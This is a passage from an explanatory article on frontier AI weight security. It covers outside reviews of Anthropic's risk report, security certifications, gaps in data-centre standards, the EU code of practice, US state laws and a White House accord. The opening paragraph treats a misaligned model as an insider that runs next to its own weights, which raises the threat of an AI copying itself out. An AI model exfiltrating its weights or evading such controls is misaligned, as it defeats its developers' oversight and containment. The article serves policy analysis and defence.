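That finding is relevant to weight security, although the reviewers did not test any locks, ports or output limits. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) groups weight security with sandboxing and code review, among the measures meant to block harmful actions. A misaligned model would be like an insider, since it already runs next to its own weights. If the public version made the monitoring look better than it was, readers have reason to be careful with the public account of weight security too.

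A later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had better terms. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

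The same terms would suit a review of weight security. A reviewer could learn the output cap, watch a trial theft, and publish whether they judge the cap low enough without disclosing the number. Anthropic said in October that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with Accenture and SecureBio. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. Judging ports and drives would also require people who know data centres, but Anthropic asks for expertise in testing models.

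### Standards written for other data centres

Developers also point to certificates. OpenAI cites ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, in which an accounting firm reports whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with both.

Both ISO 27001 and SOC 2 can cover removable media. ISO 27001 includes a control for storage media, from purchase to disposal, but a company can leave it out if it justifies the omission. A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the company itself has described. An outsider therefore can't tell from a certificate on a website whether the company has a rule about drives, or whether that rule applies to the servers that hold weights.

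In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including these two and NIST's SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that nobody designed them for AI training. Several of the gaps concern devices and channels:

- **Assets.** The standards don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data. An organisation may therefore protect a checkpoint only as a backup and forget that it is also a copy of the model.
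- **Inspection.** Ordinary data centres concentrate on traffic entering and leaving. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data flow between the machines, and the networks that link the accelerators have no points at which to inspect them.
- **Incidents.** There is no common vocabulary for weight theft or checkpoint tampering, which makes it harder to prepare for them or compare them.
- **Response.** Disconnecting a cluster to investigate an alert wastes expensive computing time, so operators have a reason to keep it running.
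- **Stray signals.** Outside classified sites, the standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaks by radio and similar routes.

The foundation advises starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems, documenting where AI hardware needs something different, and treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard follows a similar plan. Operators should also write response plans for weight theft in advance, because it is difficult to decide whether to stop a cluster during an attack.

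The analysis covers data centres that have one owner and one user and are used only to train models. Sites that are shared or serve customers are more complicated. The analysis also compares only documents, so it can show that a standard leaves out checkpoints but not that certified companies lose more of them.

### The European code

Legislators in Europe and the United States have started to ask for more than voluntary statements from developers. The table shows the position as of early December 2026.

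| Rule | Status | Particular controls? | Published plan? | Outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the law behind it is binding | Yes, or equivalents | A summary, where needed | Security reviews where internal expertise falls short |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Yes | No |
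| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No | Yes | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Not among the announced deadlines | Yes, with auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

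Of these rules, only the code's security appendix deals directly with drives. It calls for policies on removable media, to reduce malware infections and the misuse of portable devices. Developers must also keep a secure internal register of every device and location where they store weights, and set up alerts for attempts to copy weights to devices they don't manage. Data centres should admit only staff who need to be there, and developers should have the sites inspected regularly for unauthorised people and devices. Other provisions cover limits on the output rate of interfaces and checks for tampering with training data.

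For model weights, the register may be the most useful of these measures, because a developer can't sweep for stray copies, or count the drives that held weights, without knowing where the authorised copies are. The rule on removable media is less demanding because, like NIST's control MP-7, it leaves the content of the policy to the developer. The code also lets signatories replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

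The four security headings in OpenAI's published framework match four of the appendix's five parts. The framework has no heading for the general part, which contains the rule on removable media, and it doesn't mention a register of weights. OpenAI may have both controls, since under the code it needs to publish only a summary.

The AI Act gives the code some force, because since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that the Act also makes a safety policy mandatory for frontier developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was a voluntary commitment. In it, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model at the highest risk level until it has specified suitable safeguards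 and security controls.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or their own staff. The law doesn't specify any controls, so a company with no rule about drives could comply if it described its security practices and followed them.

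A developer can, however, be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This makes published promises more reliable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A company that promises weekly inspections of its server rooms breaks its framework if it misses a week, but probably wouldn't if it had promised only "inspections".

California's duty to report incidents does not cover every theft of model weights. A theft is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so the 15-day deadline may never start, although an early warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt. Under the European code, a developer that discovers a technician has taken a copy of a model should send a first report within five days, even if nobody has used the model.

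New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical incidents. The Paypers reported in November that the state had opened registration for the companies the act covers. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. If auditors measure a company against its own framework, they will have more to check in one that mentions ports, drives and registers than in one that promises layered security.

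### The White House accord

The first outside audits under a US commitment should come sooner. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic says includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported this month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

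The commitments are voluntary, and the standards may have little to do with drives, because "internal controls" in auditing usually means a company's procedures for making sure it follows its own rules. Even so, an auditor with access to the sites could ask for evidence that isn't in the companies' public lists, starting with the register of every copy of the weights, the record of drives removed from the servers that hold them, and the result of the last attempt to carry a drive out of the site.
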